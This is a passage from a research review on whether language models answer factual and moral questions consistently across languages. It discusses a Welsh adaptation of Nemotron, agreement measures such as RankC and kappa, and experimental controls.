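# Cross-lingual consistency of facts and moral judgments as evidence of a shared conceptual core in language models

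## Base models, language adaptation and the idea of a shared core

A language model is a program that predicts text, and most chat assistants run on one. Its training text usually spans many languages, so a user can ask it the same question in any of them. *Cross-lingual consistency* is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. For example, a user might ask in both English and Welsh which city is the capital of Australia, and whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare him distress. The model may answer "Canberra" both times, or "Canberra" in English and "Sydney" in Welsh. It may condone the lie in both languages or in only one.

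If a model gives matching answers when many questions are each asked in several languages, it may keep a single store of facts and values, with only the wording changing with the *prompt language*, the language of the question. If the answers differ, the model may store separate content for each language, or it may have one store that it reaches more easily from some languages than from others. Which explanation is correct affects how far anyone can trust an English-only check of a model that people use in forty languages, and what a country gets when it adapts someone else's model to its own language.

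### Stages of training

In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The chip maker NVIDIA pretrained one recent model on 25 trillion tokens, choosing the first 20 trillion for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality (*Nemotron 3 Super* technical report, 2026). A model is usually thought to acquire its languages and nearly all of its factual knowledge during pretraining.

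*Continued pretraining* trains a model further, in the same way as before, on text that the developer wants it to handle better, here mostly text in a new language. It should add fluency and some knowledge. NVIDIA did this for Indian languages when it built the successor model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the run used 100 billion tokens, 10 billion of them in Indian languages and the rest from the earlier mixture, and that scores on five Indian-language tests rose by between 5 and 10 percentage points. Part of the Indian-language text was machine-translated from English, so a model can improve in a language while some of the content it trains on still comes from the English-language web.

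*Fine-tuning* uses far less material, made up of chosen prompts with good replies. It teaches the model how to respond, including how to follow instructions, keep to a format and refuse some requests. *Preference training* is a kind of fine-tuning based on comparisons. People, or a second model that stands in for them (a *reward model*), mark one reply as better than another, and training makes the better kind more likely. Most developers expect both stages to change how the model behaves but leave its knowledge largely unchanged.

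For facts, that division of labour has direct support. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of pretrained models with those of their fine-tuned versions. They ran a true statement through a model ("The city of Paris is in France"), then a false one with Seattle in place of Paris, and copied internal states from the first run into the second, one position at a time, to find where a copy pushed the verdict from false to true. On seven sets of statements, the maps of those positions in Meta's pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and in its fine-tuned version correlated at 0.98 or higher. The internal pattern that separates true from false statements also survived fine-tuning, while the pattern behind refusals changed. Fine-tuning mostly left the location of factual knowledge unchanged, although it added some new representations and the statements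 tested were very simple.

Many developers use "base model" only for a model fresh from pretraining. A wider sense is more useful for studying how training on a new language changes an existing model. In this sense, the *base model* is any existing model that someone trains further, and the *derivative* is the result.

### Jupiter-N, a Welsh adaptation

*Language adaptation* is further training meant to make a base model work well in a particular language. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes an example. Drayson, of Locai Labs and University College London, started from Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA had already fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA lists seven supported languages for the model, not including Welsh. Drayson wanted to add Welsh and some grounding in British culture, and to improve the model's work with command-line tools.

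He fine-tuned the model in one pass through a mixture of nine datasets, with no continued pretraining. He used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The Welsh data consisted of translation pairs from the Welsh parliament's proceedings and from legislation, plus 20,000 chat exchanges that another model had translated from NVIDIA's English fine-tuning data. Counting the English halves of the pairs, the Welsh data made up about 46 million of the mixture's roughly 712 million tokens, and tool-use data made up most of the rest. The British cultural material consisted of only 1,410 examples in English, with replies generated by Alibaba's Qwen 3 model using a database of social norms. The whole mixture was about 1/35,000 the size of NVIDIA's 25 trillion tokens.

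On a 400-question Welsh test of general knowledge, the score rose from 56% to 61.25%, a gain of 21 correct answers. On a 50-question Welsh test of elementary science, it rose from 54% to 72%, a gain of nine. Drayson warns that tests of this size are noisy. Guessing would earn about 25% on a four-option test, so the base model could already answer many Welsh questions correctly, even though its maker does not claim to support the language. The pretraining crawl may well have included some Welsh. The much smaller Nemotron model that Drayson used for trial runs began at 29%, barely above guessing.

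The scores alone don't show whether the derivative learned new facts or got better at answering Welsh prompts with facts it had already learned. The second is more likely because the statutes and parliamentary debates it was trained on contain little elementary science, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate the two.

Drayson did not test the model's values. His evaluation covers instruction following, mathematics, tool use, harmful requests and Welsh knowledge, and he notes that no human has validated the cultural grounding. There is some reason to expect that the base model's moral defaults (the answers it gives when the prompt names no country, persona or viewpoint) survived. Drayson mixed in replies from the unmodified Nemotron and some of its original training data so that the derivative would keep its existing skills, and this probably preserved its existing opinions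 too.

### One store or several

The *shared conceptual core* hypothesis is that a model stores facts and values once, in a form independent of language, and turns them into the words of a particular language at the end. If this is right, the Welsh and English questions about Australia lead to the same internal record, and the two questions about the doctor lead to another.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that a model maps inputs of different kinds into one common space of internal states, where a sentence and its translation are close together. It adds that the model's dominant training language, English for Meta's Llama-2, anchors this space. Work on the insides of multilingual models has led to a similar account, which *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises in three stages. The model converts the input language into shared concepts, works on those concepts, then converts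 the result into the output language. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) cites a finding that fits this account, in which a model's middle layers contain features for concepts and the layers near the beginning and end contain features for particular languages.

Shared representations of word meanings do not imply shared beliefs. A model may represent the Welsh and English words for "capital" in the same way but link Australia to Canberra only when prompted in English. Likewise, it may represent lying in the same way in both languages but tend to give different verdicts on it. The shared-core hypothesis requires these factual links and moral verdicts to be shared too, and evidence about word meanings cannot establish that.

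The rival hypothesis is that a model learns separate content for each language. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, and Welsh and English texts differ in content. A model could learn what speakers of each language tend to write, and answer Welsh questions from the Welsh material. The opinions it gave in Welsh would then be those of people who write in Welsh online or translate into it.

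Intermediate positions may be the most realistic. A model might store facts once but retrieve them more reliably in some languages than in others. It might also share some values across languages and keep others separate. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports a result of this kind. The paper started with models trained to show concern for animals and fine-tuned some on general helpfulness and others on computer code. Helpfulness training weakened this concern while code training preserved it, and the difference appeared in every language tested. The two kinds of training also had different effects on general moral reasoning, but only in English. The useful question may therefore be which contents a model shares across languages, and the answer may differ between values.

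### Why governments and developers care

The cost of training explains why so many national models are built from existing ones. Drayson cites 39.3 million GPU-hours for training Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Jupiter-N, a derived model, took nine and a quarter hours on eight chips, or 74 GPU-hours. He offers it as a template that any country could adapt to its own language, institutions and norms, and he lists data sovereignty, national security and cultural representation among the motives. The Welsh Government wants a million Welsh speakers by 2050 and sees capable digital tools as part of the plan.

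A ministry that pays for such a model wants to know whether the adaptation changed the base model's outlook or only its language. Both possibilities give it some reason for concern. If there is a shared core, the adapted model speaks Welsh but judges as Nemotron did, whereas separate contents may give it a distinct Welsh outlook formed from statutes, parliamentary debates and translated American chat data. Developers also do most of their safety testing in English, and good conduct in English is weak evidence of good conduct in Welsh if the two languages draw on different contents.

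### The "Inherited Weights" argument

Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that most national models are foreign models with a little local data added, and that fine-tuning leaves their decisive properties unchanged. Two of his five "inheritances" are relevant here. One is knowledge, which he says comes from pretraining, since fine-tuning mainly teaches format, adds new facts slowly and makes the model invent more of them. The other is associations, cultural defaults and opinions, which he also attributes to the pretraining mixture.

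Câmara cites earlier studies for these two claims but tests neither. He measures how many more tokens the same text takes in Amharic or Guarani than in English, which is relevant to a model's cost but not its outlook. He also gives buyers eight tests to run on a model, none of which contains a moral or political question. He founded a company that develops its own language models, and he declares this conflict of interest. His argument is best read as a claim for others to test.

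The strongest evidence that models' values originate partly in pretraining comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying pretrained models showed the same difference. When Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then reward models built on Qwen remained distinct. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from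 the internal structure of 14 models. Structure matching human moral categories was present after pretraining, and later training changed parts of it.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining fixes a model's opinions. The researchers put 550 value questions to models throughout fine-tuning and had GPT-4o classify each reply as support, neutrality or opposition. One small Llama model became much more neutral on immigration when fine-tuned on real chat logs. The probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. The same model moved towards support when fine-tuned on a synthetic instruction set instead. Bhatia and colleagues leave open how much pretraining contributes. They also conclude that ordinary preference training rarely changes the stances set by fine-tuning,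 though one of their three methods raised support on climate change by 0.27. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) found larger changes during preference training in another open model, where safety-related values rose in fine-tuning and fell again in preference training.

How easily a later developer can undo a model's political leaning may depend on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned copies of a Llama model to have political preferences ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, then trained them again on a balanced set of answers. A second round of fine-tuning moved every copy close to the middle, but a common form of preference training left them almost unchanged. These preferences came from fine-tuning, however, and those learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining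 may be harder to change.

Câmara's claim seems right for most factual knowledge but too strong for values. A derivative probably keeps its base model's opinions by default, but training directly against them can remove them. Jupiter-N's 1,410 cultural examples are a weak intervention compared with such training. None of these value experiments establishes whether a change made through English text affects a model's answers in another language.

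### Facts and value judgments

Bhatia and colleagues distinguish questions of fact, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", from questions of judgment, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The factual question names no country. Someone who asks it in Japanese probably means Japan, and someone who asks it in Welsh does not, so two different figures could both be correct. Once the question specifies the country and year, it has the same right answer in every language, and any mismatch means at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers aren't necessarily right, since a model can make the same mistake in both languages, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

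When a model's value judgments differ between languages, the difference may be a fault or may be what the customer wants. Doctors and families in some countries expect frankness with the dying, and in others they expect discretion. A government might reasonably want its model to follow local practice, and would then consider identical answers everywhere a defect, particularly if they all followed American practice. But language is an unreliable guide to country. Almost every adult who speaks Welsh also speaks English, so a patient's daughter could ask about the same hospital in both languages on the same evening and get opposite advice, which no one would want.

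Consistency on facts is therefore close to a measure of quality, but consistency on values can't be judged good or bad until someone has said which differences are wanted. Drayson's aims for Jupiter-N imply that, for Wales, the model should follow British norms whichever language the user writes in. However, his cultural examples are all in English, and no one has tested whether they affect the model's replies in Welsh.

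## What matching and differing answers can show

Researchers often treat matching answers as evidence of how a model works internally. *MuBench* (2025), which presents a test set in 61 languages, says that similar answers across languages, even wrong ones, signal shared representations. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*. They point out that a single shared representation should produce matching answers, but that separate representations for each language can also produce them.

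### Four hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that the model has *one shared store* that it can reach equally well from every language. Before adaptation, such a model gives the same answers in every language, including the same mistakes. If training in Welsh then leads it to oppose lying to dying patients, its answers in English and Korean should change about as much as its Welsh ones.

A model with *separate stores* learned that Canberra is Australia's capital once from Welsh text and once from English text. Its answers match because both sets of texts describe the same world, or because much of the Welsh text was translated from English. Further training in Welsh should change only its Welsh answers. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers. If a model gives the same wrong year for an obscure battle in both languages, the two answers probably have a common source.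 Answering "Sydney" in both languages is weaker evidence, since people everywhere make that mistake.

Under *uneven access*, the model has one store but reaches it less reliably from some languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) supports a version of this and traces most factual inconsistency to the step where a model turns a language-independent concept into words in the target language. If access is uneven, answers in a weak language should scatter around the answer in a strong one. Adaptation should make them more consistent and bring them closer to the strong language's answers, with little effect elsewhere.

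Finally, fine-tuning can add *response habits*, such as refusing, hedging or presenting both sides, on top of any of these arrangements. A model that answers every question about abortion with "people disagree" is perfectly consistent, but its answers don't show what it would otherwise say. Adapting the model to a new language may overwrite a habit in that language. If so, answers on many unrelated topics should change at once, while scores on factual questions should barely change. Habits can also depend on the form of a question. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), 7.8% of test items flipped between an answer and an abstention when only the position of the answer options changed.

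| Hypothesis | Before adaptation | After it, in the new language | After it, in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared store | Same answers, same mistakes | Answers change if training alters the store | Answers change about as much |
| Separate stores, similar content | Answers match where the texts agree; mistakes often differ | Answers follow the new data | Little change |
| Uneven access to a shared store | Weaker languages give more scattered answers | Answers become steadier and closer to the strongest language's | Little change if only access improves; uneven change if the store does |
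| Response habits over any of these | Same refusals and hedges on the topics that fine-tuning covered | Habits may weaken or give way to new ones | Depends on how widely the new habit spreads |

A model with a shared store can also give different answers in different languages if it uses the prompt language as a clue to who is asking. For example, the store can contain both the British regard for Shakespeare and the Spanish regard for Cervantes, and the model may choose between them based on the language. If this fully explains the difference, naming a country in the prompt should remove it.

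In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) ran this comparison on questions about everyday life in eight languages. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Telling the models to answer as a person from a named country raised the average score only from 0.31 to 0.32 in a small Qwen model, from 0.41 to 0.42 in a Llama model and from 0.58 to 0.62 in a Gemma model. Either guesses about the user's country explain little of the difference between languages, or the models largely ignored the instruction. Resck and colleagues favour the second explanation, in which the prompt language overrides the stated identity.

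### Measuring agreement

Ifergan and colleagues say that a model knows a fact in a language if it answers a question about it correctly in that language. Their overlap measure is the share of facts known in language l1 that the model also knows in l2:

C(l1,l2) = (facts known in both l1 and l2) ÷ (facts known in l1)

The overlap between two languages depends on which one is used as the base. Suppose a model knows 80 facts in English, 40 in Welsh and 36 in both. The overlap from English to Welsh is 36/80, or 45%, while the overlap from Welsh to English is 36/40, or 90%. *MultiLoKo* (2025) uses a symmetrical measure, dividing the facts known in both languages by the facts known in either, which here gives 36/84, or 43%. Neither measure counts matching wrong answers, which may be the best evidence of a common source.

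Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed a measure called RankC that does count them. For each question, the model ranks the same N candidate answers by probability in both languages. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. RankC takes a weighted average of P@1, P@2 and so on up to P@N, with most of the weight on the first places:

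weight of P@j = e^(N−j) ÷ (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0)

The score for a pair of languages is the mean over all questions. With three candidates, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Qi and colleagues give an example about the original language of *The Godfather*. In English, the model ranks Italian first, English second and Russian third. In Spanish, it ranks Italian first, Russian second and English third. The top candidate matches, the top two have one member in common, and the top three are the same set:

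0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × ½ + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88

The model is wrong in both languages and still scores high, as the measure intends. Now suppose that the Spanish ranking were English, Italian, Russian, so that the first two places swapped. The top candidates would differ, but the top two and top three would be the same sets:

0.67 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.33

A swap at the top therefore lowers the score far more than a swap lower down. This suits users, who see only the top answer. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) instead uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares whole rankings and would give 0.5 for either swap. Two papers can thus report quite different consistency for the same model.

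RankC scores also need careful interpretation because their scale depends on the number of candidate answers. Two unrelated rankings score 47% on average with three candidates and about 16% with ten. Qi and colleagues, whose questions have about ten candidates each, treat 63% or more as high consistency because, they argue, a model whose top answers always match across two languages must score at least that. Such a model would in fact score at least about 79%, because a shared top candidate also counts towards P@2, P@3 and every later term. A model can therefore score above 63% for a pair of languages even if its top answers differ on a fair number of questions.

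### Chance agreement and the accuracy ceiling

Answers to yes-or-no moral questions often match across languages by chance. Suppose a model answers "permissible" to 80% of dilemmas in English and 80% in Welsh, and its answer to a dilemma in one language is independent of its answer in the other. Both answers will be "permissible" for 64% of the dilemmas (0.8 × 0.8) and "impermissible" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the answers will match on 68% of them.

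A family of statistics called *kappa* corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. If the model above agreed with itself on 80% of dilemmas, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.002, almost no agreement beyond chance, between Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts when it graded answers to mathematics problems in English and in Telugu.

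Resck and colleagues adapted kappa for more than two languages. They also counted each unusable reply as an answer that matches no other, because discarding such replies would make the model look more consistent than it is.

A high kappa means that the model distinguishes between cases in the same way in both languages. But kappa can hide a shared general attitude. If the model answers "permissible" 80% of the time in both languages because it has one lenient outlook, kappa discounts the agreement this produces as chance. Reports should therefore give the percentage of each answer in each language as well as kappa.

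The same problem affects factual answers when a model tends to predict the same word. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, measured how often an early multilingual model, mBERT, gave the same answer to different wordings of a question within one language. In Japanese it did so 55% of the time, slightly more often than in English, but only 13% of its Japanese answers were right. Part of the consistency came from its tendency to predict the same frequent word. The share of answer pairs that were both consistent and correct was only 9% in Japanese, against 30% in English.

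Differences in accuracy limit what the overlap measure can show. If a model knows 90 of 100 facts in English and 50 in Welsh, it can know at most 50 of the 90 English ones in Welsh, so overlap from English to Welsh cannot exceed 56%. It also cannot fall below 44%, because the model misses only 10 facts in English and so must know at least 40 of the 50 Welsh ones in both languages. Two unconnected stores of facts would give 50% on average. Every possible arrangement falls within 12 points, so a reported overlap of 52% would be almost no evidence for one arrangement over another.

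Differences in accuracy between languages can also make facts appear to transfer in one direction. Ifergan and colleagues found that a fact answered correctly in a Cyrillic-script language had roughly a 40–60% chance of being answered correctly in a Latin-script language, while the chance in the other direction was 10–20%. They suggest that facts are represented more firmly in Latin-script text, which dominates the training data, and that this makes transfer towards those languages easier. But by the definition of C, the ratio between the two chances equals the ratio between the two languages' accuracies. The models answered more questions correctly in the Latin-script languages, so most of the asymmetry would appear without any transfer.

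*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) offers a better comparison. It sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then tests whether one method gives more consistent answers than another within each group. Pairs in which both answers are wrong are the most useful here. On a four-option test, two random wrong answers match a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest a common source, unless one wrong option is more attractive than the others whatever the language.

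### Carry-over

Comparing a model before and after training is more informative than a single set of answers, because a change made in one language can be followed into the others. *Carry-over* is the part of the change that appears in languages other than the one used for training:

carry-over = (change in another language) ÷ (change in the trained language)

In an invented example, a model agrees with the statement "A doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare him distress" in 70% of its replies in every language. A developer then trains it in Welsh on material that opposes such lies, and agreement in Welsh falls 30 points to 40%. If agreement in the other languages falls only to 66%, carry-over is 4/30, or 13%. If it falls to 44%, carry-over is 26/30, or 87%. Low carry-over is evidence for separate stores, and high carry-over for a shared store. If access is uneven, carry-over should vary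 from language to language.

Neither figure is conclusive on its own. With 200 replies in each language, a measured 66% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it might not differ from 70%. The carry-over calculation also fails when training has little effect. If Welsh agreement fell only from 70% to 67%, a chance two-point drop in English would appear as 67% carry-over.

Training can also disturb a model's answers in other languages for reasons unrelated to the opinion in question. Ifergan and colleagues examined a Llama model extended to Chinese and a Mistral model extended to Hebrew. Each answered more questions correctly in its new language but fewer in English, even though the extra training had included English text. Researchers who tracked only English answers could mistake this kind of loss for carry-over. A second derivative trained on the same amount of neutral Welsh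 text would control for this. If agreement in the other languages falls to 66% in that model too, the opinion training has no carry-over.

High carry-over may also come from a response habit. A model that has learned to say "disagree" more often will reject the statement about doctors in every language, regardless of how it judges lying. Testing the opposite statement, that a doctor must always tell a dying patient the truth, would reveal this habit because the model would reject that too. The training data should also contain no English. Much of Jupiter-N's Welsh data came as translation pairs, so the English halves could have directly changed the model's English answers.

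### Controls for a fair test

Two answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the choice of language. The most basic control is to ask the question in several wordings within one language, which shows how much disagreement wording alone causes. If English paraphrases get matching answers 80% of the time and English–Welsh pairs 76%, changing the language has made little difference.

Some models do very badly on this baseline. Fierro and Søgaard found that mBERT gave matching answers to English paraphrases only 54% of the time, and that removing the final full stop raised its consistency in Chinese by 5 points. Newer models are probably more consistent, but wording can still change the result for political questions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave several models the Political Compass questionnaire in different languages. Changing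 the language moved GPT-3.5 by 2.125 points on the economic axis with the official wording, but by only −0.031 with paraphrased statements. The study as a whole still found differences between languages, but testing only GPT-3.5 with the official wording would have shown a sizeable effect that largely depended on phrasing.

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on a second try. Repeated sampling accounts for this variation. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found significantly more of it in languages with less training data, so taking a single answer per language will make the answers in those languages look more different than they are.

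Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used this variation to test whether languages have separate stores of knowledge or uneven access to the same knowledge. For example, they asked when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, a fact drawn from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year, 1992, in Hindi but often misses it in Hebrew. If the model had no access to the fact in Hebrew, its guesses should fall almost anywhere in history, and pooling many answers should only make the disagreement between the two languages clearer. If access were merely unreliable, the guesses should cluster around 1992, and pooling should bring the two languages together.

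They sampled ten answers per question from each of five models and found that pooling the answers steadily reduced the gap. They estimated that random scatter, rather than a different underlying answer, explained the gap for about 90% of questions on one test and 95% on another. This is strong evidence for uneven access to facts, particularly because the first test uses facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. A separate store of facts learned from Hebrew text would contain little about Kreeda Bharti. The 90% figure is rough, though, because it relies on a second model's numerical summaries of free-text answers, and different answers can have similar summaries.

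Many studies avoid random variation by always taking the model's most probable next word, as Ifergan and colleagues do. This makes results repeatable but can mislead. On the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini gave 1986 every time under a similar setting, while its ordinary answers averaged 1991.7. A researcher who saw only 1986 might conclude that the model held a firm but mistaken belief.

The same approach should work for moral questions, even though they have no right answer for replies to cluster around. If a model condones the doctor's lie in 90% of English replies and 60% of Welsh ones, most replies in both languages condone it, and the Welsh replies may just vary more. Random variation would be a weaker explanation if most English replies condoned the lie and most Welsh ones condemned it, or the reverse.

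Translation can bias a comparison in either direction. Errors exaggerate differences between languages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied English tests that DeepL had translated into other European languages. Translation errors were associated with a loss of about 6 to 8 percentage points in accuracy, even after the researchers allowed for flaws in the English originals. One French question translated "Wrong" as "Faux", meaning "false", which turned a question about morality into one about fact. Researchers studying values could easily mistake a model's answer to such a question for a French moral outlook.

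Machine translation can also hide differences between languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models fine-tuned to choose between options, using the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. In all 23 combinations of test and language, the models scored higher on the machine version. On a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% in machine translation and 94.1% in human translation, so machine translation hid about three quarters of the gap between English and the human translation. Du and colleagues think machine translations stay close to the English and are easier for models to handle. Some of the human translations may also have been worse than the machine ones. Either way, a model tested on machine-translated Welsh may seem more consistent across languages than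 it would to someone who writes ordinary Welsh.

Human translation reviewed by a second speaker is the best available standard, though it matters less for simple facts. Native speakers who checked Fierro and Søgaard's question templates in 11 languages rejected 16% of them and amended another 20%, but the corrections hardly changed the results. A moral dilemma gives a translator many more ways to shift the emphasis than those templates, which were short phrases such as "[X] was born in [Y]".

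Option order matters most for surveys. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gives two versions of a question about the importance of religion, one with options running from "Very important" to "Not at all important" and the other with the reverse order. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed answer scales this way for a small model, Phi-3-mini, average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92% of the time.

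A preference for options in a particular position can create false agreement between languages, since translators normally keep the options in their original order. A model that tends to pick the last option will tend to pick the same one in English, Welsh and Korean. Presenting every question in each order and averaging the results removes most of the problem. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this for its pairs of moral violations and describes the practice as standard.

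For models that reason before they answer, researchers also need to record the language of the reasoning. A model may read a dilemma in Welsh but reason about it in English, so matching verdicts might reflect English reasoning rather than values the model applies in both languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) therefore treats input language and reasoning language as separate variables.

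### Why persistence does not prove a shared core

Suppose that a study applies all these controls to a national model and finds that its moral answers match those of its base model in every language, including the new one. This would not be strong evidence of a shared core that adaptation could not reach, because the training may have been too light to change any store, shared or separate, as Jupiter-N's cultural training probably was. Light training leaves old answers in place under all four hypotheses, so matching answers after such training do not favour any of them.

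Heavier training would not help if the new-language data repeated the old values, as translated English chats or replies written by the base model may do. A derivative could learn a completely separate set of Welsh values from that data and still give the base model's answers, because the data came from the base model or one with similar values.

If a model is trained further in one language and its answers in other languages stay the same, this is informative only when the training data contradicts the base model's defaults and is strong enough to change the answers in the trained language. In that case, the unchanged answers count against a shared core, because if all the languages drew on a single store, their answers would have changed too.

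## Factual questions asked in many languages

Early tests of multilingual knowledge gave small models sentences with a blank to fill, and the answers were inconsistent even within one language. In 2022 Fierro and Søgaard tested mBERT and XLM-R, a larger model trained on web text in 100 languages. They took an existing English set that covers 38 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, in about nine wordings each, and machine-translated it into 45 other languages. On average, each model gave the same answer to two wordings in the same language 43% of the time. English and Vietnamese were among the most consistent languages.

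A year later, Qi and colleagues compared languages with each other. They built a dataset in which every question and candidate answer exists in all the languages. It has 6,792 questions in 17 languages, and a smaller version has 3,070 questions in 53. Average agreement on RankC, their ranking measure, was low in all the models they tried and lowest in BLOOM-3b, an open model with 3 billion parameters, at 25%. Unrelated rankings of ten candidates would score about 16%, so a typical pair of languages did only a little better than chance. But the pairs varied widely. English scored 52% with Spanish and 49% with Vietnamese, but 26% with Hungarian and 24% with Greek.

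Larger models were more accurate but not much more consistent across languages. From the smallest BLOOM model in the comparison (560 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion), accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, while average RankC rose by only 2 points. These models are all tiny by current standards, so the result is only weak evidence about much larger ones.

Qi and colleagues also found that, across the 53 languages, RankC correlated at 0.61 to 0.65 with the share of tokens that two languages have in common in ordinary text, but only at 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely related the languages are. Russian and Ukrainian were the most consistent pair in BLOOM-3b, but when asked where David Cameron worked, the model answered "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian. Those two questions shared few tokens, which fits the pattern. Qi and colleagues conclude that facts may pass between languages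 mainly through shared pieces of words, which would be much shallower than sharing a common store of concepts. A correlation can't establish that, but it does suggest that some answers match because their spelling matches.

In their last experiment, which was very small, they used a method that rewrites a single fact in a model's weights. They made BLOOM-3b prefer a false answer in English, such as that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft, and then asked about the same fact in four other languages. They edited six facts and give detailed scores for three in the main paper. In Spanish and Vietnamese, the change was usually larger than in English, ranging from 99% to 153% of the English change. In Hungarian and Greek, it ranged from 11% to 64%, and the model still preferred the true answer.

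The 64% is hard to reconcile with a sharp divide between languages that share knowledge and languages that don't, though Qi and colleagues call the pattern very clear. BLOOM's official training languages also include neither Hungarian nor Greek, so weak carry-over may reflect how little of either language the model had learned. Qi and colleagues also chose names with the same tokens in every language, which made it easier for the edit to carry over.

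### How consistency develops during pretraining

Finding out when a model's answers in different languages began to agree requires testing copies saved during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* with OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published such copies along with the training text. They tested each copy on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using questions from KLAR, the dataset built for *Lost in Multilinguality*. The last copy was trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, most of them English.

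For most languages, accuracy and consistency with English rose together, and the two curves had nearly the same shape. The measure itself explains much of this. Like *MultiLoKo*, Liu and colleagues divided the facts known in both languages by the facts known in either. Almost every fact that OLMo got right in another language, it also got right in English. The number known in both is then simply the number known in the weaker language, and the number known in either is the English total:

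consistency ≈ accuracy in the weaker language ÷ accuracy in English

If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly in English and 30% in Greek, consistency can't exceed 30/80, or 37.5%, however the model stores the facts. When Greek accuracy improves, consistency has to improve too, so the rising consistency curve adds hardly any evidence of a shared store beyond the accuracy curve.

Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 training steps, or 209 billion tokens, and barely improved afterwards. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off much lower, typically before step 2,000. Languages in the Latin script kept improving, including Turkish, which is unrelated to English. Greek, a distant relative of English with its own alphabet, stopped improving early. The other languages did not follow the English curve, so facts learned in English were not automatically available in every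 language.

Repetition in the training data did predict success. Liu and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", as spelled in the relevant language. The logarithm of that count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the final model recalled the fact. It looks as if the model learns facts separately in each language, from that language's texts, as the separate-stores hypothesis predicts.

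But the model also answered correctly about some facts that had rarely appeared in its training data in the language of the question. There were 209 of these in Arabic. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, which happened largely in the early stages of training. As evidence, they found that the model's internal states for a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, though, because they were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is in, where guesses are often right. Transfer from English therefore probably occurred in OLMo, but on a limited scale, and the result comes from a single model trained heavily on English.

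### The cross-lingual knowledge barrier

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, mixed languages within each question so that a model couldn't rely on having learned the material separately in each language. They took MMLU, an English four-option test covering 57 subjects, and presented the question and each option in languages chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. A person fluent in all five should do about as well as on the English version. A model that stores knowledge separately for each language would have to connect, for example, a French question to a German answer, a combination unlikely to appear in its training data.

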